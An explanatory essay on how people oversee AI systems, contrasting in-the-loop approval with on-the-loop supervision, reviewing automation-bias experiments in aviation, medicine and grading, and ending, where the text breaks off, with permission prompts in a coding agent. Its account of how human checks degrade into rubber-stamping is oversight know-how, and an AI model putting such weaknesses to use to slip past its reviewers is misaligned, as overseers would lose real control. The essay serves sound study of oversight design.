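# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-AI co-working: how each works as oversight and where each fails

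## Three ways to place a person beside an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor AI systems and step in when an output could do harm. Hospitals, employers, armed forces and software companies use it, and European Union law requires it for high-risk systems. People work beside AI systems in three main ways. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person contributes something, such as an approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, and a person can stop, change or override it. In co-working, the person and the system each do part of the task and respond to each other's work before producing a result.

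The three ways differ widely even for a single medical decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding. A hospital could install such a tool in any of the three ways.

With the radiologist in the loop, the tool drafts a report and the hospital's software holds the draft until she signs it. If she does nothing, no report goes out and the patient waits.

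With the radiologist on the loop, the tool sends each report straight to the emergency doctor while the radiologist watches the reports arrive on a screen. She may withdraw or correct any report, but she isn't required to act on any of them. Unless she intervenes, a report stands even if it is wrong.

In co-working, the radiologist and the tool produce the report together. She marks a region that worries her, and the tool measures it and compares it with last year's scan. She rejects one of the tool's own marks and asks it to check again near the skull base. Both have to act, so if she stops halfway, the report is usually left half finished.

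A radiologist's absence causes delays in one hospital and lets errors through in another, even though the scan, the software and the radiologist are the same.

### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts the ways people take part in a running AI system by what happens by default. Baum and Laux, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the Oxford Internet Institute, think the picture of a person "in" or "on" a loop hides more than it explains, and they replace it with a question about causes.

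Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if every default run of the process produces an output without them, but in some possible run they prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. Baum and Laux call the in-the-loop contribution constitutive, comparing the person to a gate, and the on-the-loop contribution corrective, comparing the person to a switch.

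The definitions apply to a decision process, and a machine or a job may contain several. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, so whether the car has a "human in the loop" depends on which decision is meant. Changing a setting can also move the same people from one arrangement to the other. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), who study how engineers divide work between people and machines, give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which fires only after the operator authorises the engagement in semi-automatic mode but fires unless the operator overrides it in automatic mode.

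A person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however routine signing has become. A doctor who signs two hundred reports a day without reading them is still in the loop, because an unsigned report has no effect. The term describes the person's position in the process and doesn't imply that they review anything carefully.

By contrast, a supervisor who watches and chooses not to intervene makes no causal difference to an output that would have taken effect anyway. Baum and Laux do not conclude that the watching was pointless, because the supervisor was ready to stop a defective output. They add that a supervisor who does intervene becomes a necessary cause of that outcome. A supervisor who intervenes often can therefore look like an approver, but the outputs they leave alone take effect without anyone's action.

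### Supervision in real time, afterwards and in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop supervision by when the person can act. In synchronous supervision, someone watches a dashboard in real time and can intervene at once. In asynchronous supervision, a person checks the system periodically, by reading the daily logs or running a weekly audit. They can then correct its future behaviour, for example by adjusting a parameter or ordering retraining. In anticipatory supervision, a person sets the system's limits and permissions before it acts.

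Elapsed time does not separate real-time from periodic supervision. If a bank's system makes loan decisions all day and releases them only after an evening review, a reviewer who catches a bad one still catches it before the applicant hears. Baum and Laux count this as synchronous supervision with a delay. The test is whether the intervention can come before the particular output takes effect. (If nothing could leave the bank without the reviewer's approval, the reviewer would be a gate again.)

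Every design choice constrains what a system later does, so anticipatory supervision needs a further limit on what counts. Baum and Laux include a choice only if it concerns a system already in service, suits a specific deployment, and can be revised after people see how the system behaves. In their example of emergency braking, a driver cannot veto a manoeuvre that is over in a fraction of a second, but someone can adjust the trigger's sensitivity within the range the law allows. Baum and Laux expect this form of supervision to matter more for AI agents, which use tools such as file editors and command lines to carry out many steps that may be too fast and too numerous for a person to follow. The drawback is that nobody judges the individual decisions, because the supervisor only judges in advance whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough.

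Periodic review is already in use in some places. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight in less critical tasks, classes its own setting as asynchronous under Baum and Laux's scheme. The researchers expect such work to spread because it lets a few people cover more autonomous systems.

In Utah, prescription renewals are due to pass through several of these arrangements in turn. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 retrospectively. Fortune (2026) gave the first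 threshold as 250 renewals in each category of medication, with 10% of later interactions going to review. A doctor who checks a renewal before it goes out can block it. When the check comes afterwards, the patient may already have the tablets, and the doctor's findings help later patients.

In April 2026, when the pilot was still in its first phase, the state wrote in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician reviews every refill. In *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". Both halves of that remark can be true on the causal definition. In a small sample from the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.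 A rate like that could come from careful doctors checking a good system or from hurried doctors approving recommendations with little scrutiny, and knowing that the doctor is a gate does not help to tell which.

### The ten levels of automation

Long before the present wave of AI, engineers ranked such arrangements on a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published ten levels of automation in 1978, and Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the list its best-known form in 2000. In plain words it runs as follows:

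1. The computer offers no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human if the human asks.
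9. The computer acts, and informs the human if the computer so decides.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

The 2000 version also split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so a system can rank high on the scale at one stage and low at another. For example, an alarm may gather and analyse data by itself but leave the response to a nurse.

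Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is unlike the others on the scale, because the action no longer needs the person's approval and goes ahead unless she vetoes it. Suppose a colleague calls the radiologist away for ten minutes. At level 5 the report waits for her return, but at level 6, with a five-minute veto window, it goes out before she is back. The step from level 2 to level 3, by comparison, only gives the computer a little more of the sorting. Baum and Laux offer their distinction as a complement to the scale, which remains useful for ranking how much authority a machine has. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, so a person can at best undo the action or change the next one, and only if they find out about it.

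Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the scale on other grounds. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a single line from human control to computer automation forces designers to accept less of one to get more of the other. He puts human control and automation on separate axes instead. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, because there is no time for a person to act. Playing the piano takes a lot of human control and almost no automation. A surgical robot can have plenty of both, because the automation lets the surgeon cut more precisely in places that are hard to reach. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

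Shneiderman's axes measure amounts of human control and automation, so they do not by themselves show whether a person is a gate or a switch. But they help show how much control a person in either position has. The Boeing 737 MAX is one of his cases of excessive automation. Its makers left an automatic flight-control function out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch it off. An override is of little use to a crew who do not know that the function exists.

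### Judgement formed separately or through the system

Two people can hold the same causal position but think differently. One radiologist reads the scan and forms a view before looking at the tool's findings, while another sees the scan only through the tool's coloured highlights. Both sign the report, so both are gates, but the value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is of the first.

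Baum and Laux therefore add another dimension, the distinction between complementary and hybrid intelligence. In complementary intelligence, the person and the system each form their own judgement and then combine the results. In hybrid intelligence, the person's judgement depends on how the system represents the case. The relation is complementary if the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. Baum and Laux allow that this is a matter of degree and that nobody has yet worked out how to measure it.

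The two dimensions are independent, so they give four combinations, and Baum and Laux give an example of each. A judge who uses a risk score when deciding on parole is in the loop with separate judgement. Nothing happens until the judge rules, and the judge weighs the score alongside legal reasoning and personal impressions of the case. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display is in the loop with joint judgement. The display merges earlier images, live sensor data and the AI's tissue labels into what the surgeon sees, and without it the surgeon could not perceive the same boundaries. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard is on the loop with separate judgement, because the robots pick and travel by themselves and the operator steps in based on his or her own knowledge of warehouses.

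In the fourth case, a clinician supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The system raises alerts by itself, and the clinician can override its priorities or change its thresholds. After long use, though, the clinician's own sense of which patients are likely to deteriorate has come to resemble the system's predictions. The clinician can still disagree with an alert, but does so using ideas partly learned from the system. Baum and Laux call this position precarious, because good supervision requires some ability to assess the system independently. A hospital could not spot the problem from an organisation chart, because this clinician and a fully independent one would hold the same position on it.

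On the causal dimension, co-working usually puts the person in the loop, because the result needs the person's share of the work. But this depends on what happens when the person stops giving input. If a writing assistant waits for the next instruction, its user is in the loop. If a coding agent would finish the program alone, the programmer is on the loop, even if they correct it often. On the dimension of judgement, co-working can fall on either side. Baum and Laux distinguish between depending on each other for the task and depending on each other in thinking. Members of a team can rely heavily on each other's work and still reach their own views independently.

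How closely a person works with a system is therefore separate from whether they are in or on the loop. A person whose contribution is already necessary does not become more necessary by contributing more often, and someone can move from separate to joint judgement without any change in who must act. Baum and Laux observe that joint judgement tends to grow where people are in the loop, because they spend long hours engaged with the system. Shneiderman would drop the language of partnership altogether. He argues that computers are not teammates or collaborators, and that designers who treat them as such lose sight of who is responsible. His objection is about how to design and describe these systems, and does not change the distinction between the two dimensions.

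### The same words for different things

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) divides the categories differently. It uses the theory of computation to model the AI system as an oracle machine, which computes by itself but can pause to ask an outside source a question, in this case a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and a bare emergency stop does not count.

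This gives three classes. In trivial monitoring, the person gets no real question from the machine and so can only let the output through or stop it. In endpoint action, the person answers exactly one real question, at the end, and that answer is the output. In involved interaction, the person answers more than one, perhaps with no fixed limit, and the work passes back and forth. For example, a route planner that shows a driver one route to accept or reject belongs to trivial monitoring. If it shows several routes and the driver chooses one, that is endpoint action. If the driver works out the destination, timing and stops with the planner, that is involved interaction.

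The two schemes classify the routine sign-off differently. Chiodo and colleagues liken a person who can only accept or reject to a human on the loop, and hold that the more real questions a person has to answer, the more firmly they are in the loop. Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop if their acceptance is required. They disagree because Chiodo and colleagues track how much of the person's judgement can reach the result, while Baum and Laux track whether the result needs the person at all. Baum and Laux's distinction is more useful for predicting what an inattentive person will let through, and Chiodo and colleagues' is more useful for judging whether an attentive person can improve a decision beyond refusing it.

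They also admit a limit to their abstraction. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes. Mathematically, a single choice from a list of all those routes could replace the questions, but a driver who could answer twenty questions could never read a list that long.

*Preposition Salad* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) finds that academia, government and industry use "human-in-the-loop" and "human-AI teaming" so inconsistently that readers cannot tell what kind of oversight or collaboration a writer means. In an earlier talk, Singh and Szajnfarber noted that people had applied "human-in-the-loop" to self-driving cars, missile defence and email filters. The confusion arises partly because the term has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop was there to prevent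 unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human supplied labels and feedback from which a model could learn. A user of an AI agent may now do all three.

Practitioners often treat "in" and "on" as stages of trust. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described the human in the loop as the present default, and many anticipated a move to on-the-loop supervision. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. An organisation can do this one type of decision at a time, but for each type the change happens all at once, when the system stops waiting for human approval. A participant who worked on defence surveillance said that national law rules out on-the-loop deployment for lethal decisions, however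 capable or trusted the technology is, because it requires human responsibility for them.

### Operating a system and overseeing it

Baum and Laux call someone on the loop an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They don't quantify "substantially" and say that doing so is hard without an agreed standard for what is safe enough. On their account, overseeing is an on-the-loop role. A person who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thought is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

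A conscientious approver may reduce risk as much as any supervisor. Baum and Laux allow for this because one person can hold both roles in their account. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, also treat the positions in their framework as roles, of which one person may fill several. In their head-scan example, a radiologist is the tool's user when she uses it to reach a diagnosis, and its overseer when she notices that it has missed a bleed, overrides it and reports the pattern to the people who maintain it. Mitchell and colleagues see the same overlap with AI agents, which ask users for permission while working on those users' own tasks.

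Baum and Laux see a conflict in making the same person both operator and overseer. As operator, the person helps run the process and has cases to finish, perhaps with a queue waiting. As overseer, they should stand back and ask whether the process ought to run this way at all, but their work as operator gives them an interest in the answer. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against available evidence, may also be strongest in someone who works with its suggestions all day.

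Taking the person out of the operating role brings problems of its own. People become familiar with a system by operating it, and a supervisor who only watches has to stay alert without that engagement. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on the "ironies of automation," in which she argued that automation leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it.

Where one person has to hold both roles, Baum and Laux propose two remedies. The first is to place other people behind the front-line operator. Gaube and colleagues describe three such layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance, and neither has to get through the morning's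 scans. The second remedy is to show the operator where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Baum and Laux claim only that these measures ease the conflict, and their conceptual paper tests neither experimentally. Adding people can also diffuse responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers.

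## Why people accept wrong machine advice

A radiologist can let a wrong report through whether they have to sign every report or can withdraw any report. One common cause is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's suggestion, or assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite the available evidence.

The bias builds up gradually. At first a person searches for problems directly, region by region on a scan or gauge by gauge in a cockpit. Then a system takes over part of the search and reports what it finds. Because it is usually right, the person begins to treat its report as a substitute for searching, looking where the system points and less carefully elsewhere. This saves effort and does no harm while the system is right, but when it is wrong, the person is no longer doing the search that would have exposed the mistake.

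Relying on a machine can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the machine fails to flag, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. If the head-scan tool fails to highlight a small bleed, the radiologist might miss it too, which would be an error of omission. She would make an error of commission if the tool marked a harmless calcium deposit as blood and she reported a bleed that a closer look would have ruled out. To avoid the first error she has to search the scan without a prompt, while to avoid the second she only has to check the specific finding the tool marked.

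*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts a wrong approval as bias only if the person could have recognised the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction with no other instrument to consult has made a mistake but is not biased. The same goes for people whose employer gives them no time to check. The paper applies this to reports that Israeli military analysts approved targets from the Lavender system after only a few seconds each. If the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the fault lay in how the army used the system.

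### The flight simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka details the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this line of research.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters told the students beforehand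 that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students without the aid missed an average of 3% of the six silent events, while students with it missed 41%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 65% of the six wrong instructions, even though the accurate gauges were on the same screen. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

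Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. By Skitka's averages, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, but about two fewer on the events where it was silent and four fewer on those where it gave wrong instructions. If students behaved the same way however often the aid failed, its overall benefit would disappear once it failed on about one event in five. This is only a rough guide, because they would probably check more as failures mounted. An airline that looked only at total accuracy would have bought the aid without noticing the new errors.

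The aid didn't free attention for other work either. The aided students tracked the target no better than the others and rated the task as equally difficult.

Skitka gave Aviation Today several possible explanations. People take mental shortcuts, and they put less effort into a shared task, even one shared with a computer. They also feel less responsible for the outcome, and some treat the computer as an authority that knows better. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which gives the responsibility explanation some support. But Skitka asked them only after the flights, and the analysis included just 39 students, so the correlation can't show what caused what. In another experiment, she compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped watch the same displays. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error.

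Professional pilots make these errors too. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire. Yet the same pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulator study, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

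### Failing to look, and following anyway

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. A person can be complacent for months without making a wrong decision if the system makes no mistakes in that time. Automation bias appears in the person's decisions. Complacency often leads to it, but a person can also check carefully, see that the evidence conflicts with the machine's advice, and still follow that advice.

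Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees on their later judgement. A colleague's guess can anchor a doctor just as a computer's can. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. One of the researchers called this a form of automation bias. Some of it may be plain anchoring, since the effect of order alone does not show whether it mattered that the suggestion came from a machine.

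Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person looks at the evidence and follows the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as a kind of negligence, close to complacency, and the strong form as unwarranted deference to the system.

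In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

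A sceptic could say that these experts had good grounds to defer if they were unsure of their estimates and had found the AI reliable before. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, whatever the person's confidence in their own judgement. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy but isn't confident. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, and still accepts its high-risk label.

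The loan officer is a better example than the pathologists because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system on this applicant. The pathologists' 38 bad outcomes against 29 good ones don't show that any one expert should have known better at the time. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players judged whether a partner would cooperate and some then received advice. Among players who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% of those without advice cooperated, compared with 44% of those an AI advised to cooperate. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect, so low confidence alone doesn't easily explain why players followed the AI.

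The two forms probably need different remedies. A clearer display of the gauges may help someone who didn't look at them, but it offers little to someone who read them and still deferred to the machine. People also defer for reasons other than bias. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable, yet preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions.

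### Physicians and planted errors

Language models give advice in fluent prose, and people often consult them by choice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors who choose to consult a language model from accepting wrong advice. They ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

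Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references or both. The 22 physicians in the control group could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

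Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. In the preprint, the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of the physicians' leading diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the loss in the three flawed ones. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the unadjusted loss on the other three was about 23 points. The averages also include some physicians who never consulted the model. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, but the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the model's own accuracy matters little here. A 20-hour course did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether the course helped,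 because every participant had taken it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to interpreting the result as automation bias. They argue that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the trial does not isolate an effect of the machine. A misleading note from a senior colleague might have lowered the scores just as much.

A better comparison would give some physicians the same recommendations, word for word, under a colleague's name. Each label would appear on both right and wrong advice, so researchers could measure whether scores fall further under the AI label when the advice is wrong. If the fall were the same under both labels, doctors would be prone to follow bad advice whatever its source, whereas a larger fall under the AI label would mean that attributing the advice to a machine made the problem worse. The trial would also need a group with no advice, because Qazi and colleagues'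 control group had good advice on every case. The gap between their groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Although the source of the error makes no difference to a patient, it matters to a hospital deciding what to change. Presenting the AI as less authoritative would help only if doctors were responding to the fact that the advice came from an AI.

### The same wrong grade under two labels

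In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work graded 5 out of 10 and randomly attributed the grade to either a human colleague or an AI grader. They also varied the work, so that the grade was either too harsh (a fair mark was 8) or too lenient (a fair mark was 2). A list marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Each teacher then graded the work.

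When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they believed the grade came from an AI. Their own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark when the grade was labelled as human and 1.58 points when it was labelled as AI. Controlling for the teachers' characteristics increased the difference to 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

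These figures support both sides of the dispute over Qazi and colleagues' trial. In the harsh case, most of the remaining error also appeared when the advice was attributed to a colleague, which fits the view that bad advice does harm whatever its source. The AI label added a smaller amount of error, and only in one direction. However, the survey included an answer key on the page, which real grading does not have. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and fatigue could lead teachers to rely on the AI more, or to judge more independently.

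It is less clear why harshness matters. Goulas and colleagues analysed the teachers' perceptions statistically and attribute most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. But they asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, and teachers rated human graders as more able than AI ones in both scenarios, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The AI label made the clearest difference among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology, although some of the group comparisons are uncertain. A school that picked the teachers most confident with technology to check an AI grader might be choosing those most inclined to leave its harsh marks unchanged.

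Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, apply a similar design to medicine. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose and treat urinary infections in written cases, before and after seeing new evidence. The physicians saw it either as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy either way. Adding cases in which the evidence is wrong would bring the design close to the comparison the trial in Pakistan lacks.

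### When the results contradict the machine

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested in two online experiments whether physicians overcome the bias when they can see how their patients fare. Participants saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". For each patient, they decided whether to give a drug still in development and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

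In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 for both the "highly sensitive" patients and the others. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the first group and rated its effectiveness at 69.5. They gave it to 56% of the second group and rated it at 51. Many patients in the second group therefore went without a drug that would have helped them.

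In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated the drug 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest.

The physicians' own choices were part of the reason. In the second experiment they gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, or about 23 of the 30. Patients recovered at the same 70% rate with or without the drug, so a typical physician saw about 16 recoveries after giving it and fewer than five after withholding it. The recoveries after treatment were easier to remember because there were more of them. By following the label, the physicians collected evidence that seemed to confirm it. They could have found the error by withholding the drug more often and comparing the rates, but a doctor who believes in a treatment is reluctant to do that.

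Vinas and colleagues warn against applying this directly to hospitals. Their physicians had no patient histories and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI, and doctors have good reason to follow classifications that others have tested. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection also applies here, because neither experiment included a group that received labels from a human. But Vinas's team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without explicitly saying that the classification came from an AI, which makes it less likely that the effect is due only to the advice coming from a machine. The problem for oversight remains that feedback may not correct a reviewer whose decisions shape it.

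### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice from machines, sometimes after seeing a system fail once, even when it performs better than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A hospital that responds to automation bias by telling its doctors to distrust the machine can end up with algorithm aversion instead.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while additional information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, although the two can draw on the same evidence. If a doctor and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their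 agreement is weaker confirmation than if each had found a different sign.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so the physicians with access missed most of the improvement it could have offered.

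People can trust machine advice too much, but they can also make too little use of it. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial lost accuracy by accepting bad advice, and those in Goh and colleagues' trial gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them. The pathologists made both kinds of change in a single experiment.

### How to measure the bias

How often people accept a system's advice is weak evidence of whether they are biased. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. A careful reviewer accepts those 900 and rejects the other 100. A careless reviewer rejects one recommendation in ten at random, and so accepts 810 right ones and 90 wrong ones. Both accept 90% of the recommendations. The 91% agreement rate between Doctronic's physicians and its prescription system is ambiguous in the same way.

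Researchers have to count acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, so they need to know which advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues controlled the advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

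Comparing readers' decisions after right and wrong advice still doesn't show what they would have decided unaided. To find out, researchers can record a person's own answer, show the advice, and then record the final answer. When the person and the advice disagree and one of them is right, there are four possible results.

| Own answer | Advice | Final answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person followed bad advice |
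| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice |

The rate of harmful deference is the first row's count divided by the total of the first two rows. The 38 harmful changes among the pathologists were 7% of all 560 assisted estimates, but in many of those estimates the AI's advice was not wrong. The chance that an expert with a correct assessment gives in to wrong advice must therefore be higher than 7%, perhaps much higher. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice may reduce the bias that researchers want to measure, because people who see the advice first tend to defer more.

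Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these counts, because people who express doubts about a system may follow it anyway. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still missed many of the events it did not announce. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment followed the labels regardless of their views on AI in general or on this system's reliability. Attitudes have some relevance, since Skitka's students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions also followed fewer of them.

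Even a correct count of accepted errors does not prove that anyone acted unreasonably. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a system is right in 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the doctor is right and the system wrong in 4% (0.80 × 0.05). A doctor who always defers to the system will therefore be right in about 83% of their disagreements (19 out of 23). If the doctor knows only these averages, always deferring is the best policy, although it means accepting every error the system makes.

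Skitka, Mosier and Burdick avoided this difficulty by giving students gauges that were always accurate, so following an instruction that contradicted them was plainly a mistake. Most real reviewers have no such gauge. The doctor's policy is sensible, but it provides no oversight, because the hospital would get the same decisions without the doctor. To add anything, the doctor needs evidence that helps identify the 4% of cases in which the system is wrong, and the time and willingness to act on it.

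## Approving each action before it happens

An approval gate is a point at which a system stops until a person says yes or no. For example, a developer who works all day with an AI agent that writes software may face dozens or even hundreds of these decisions, usually while doing something else.

### What a yes or a no does

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a failing test. In manual mode, it can read the project's files without permission, but it must ask before editing a file or running a command that might change something.

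A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command ("npm test") and the question of whether to proceed. The developer can answer in four ways. A plain yes runs the command once. A second kind of yes also saves a rule that lets the agent run the tests in that project without asking in future sessions. A third kind of yes runs the command and hands later decisions to an automatic check. A no blocks the command, and the agent then normally stops and waits unless the developer has typed a reason, in which case it receives the reason and continues the task. The program around the language model enforces these answers, so a refusal does not depend on the model complying.

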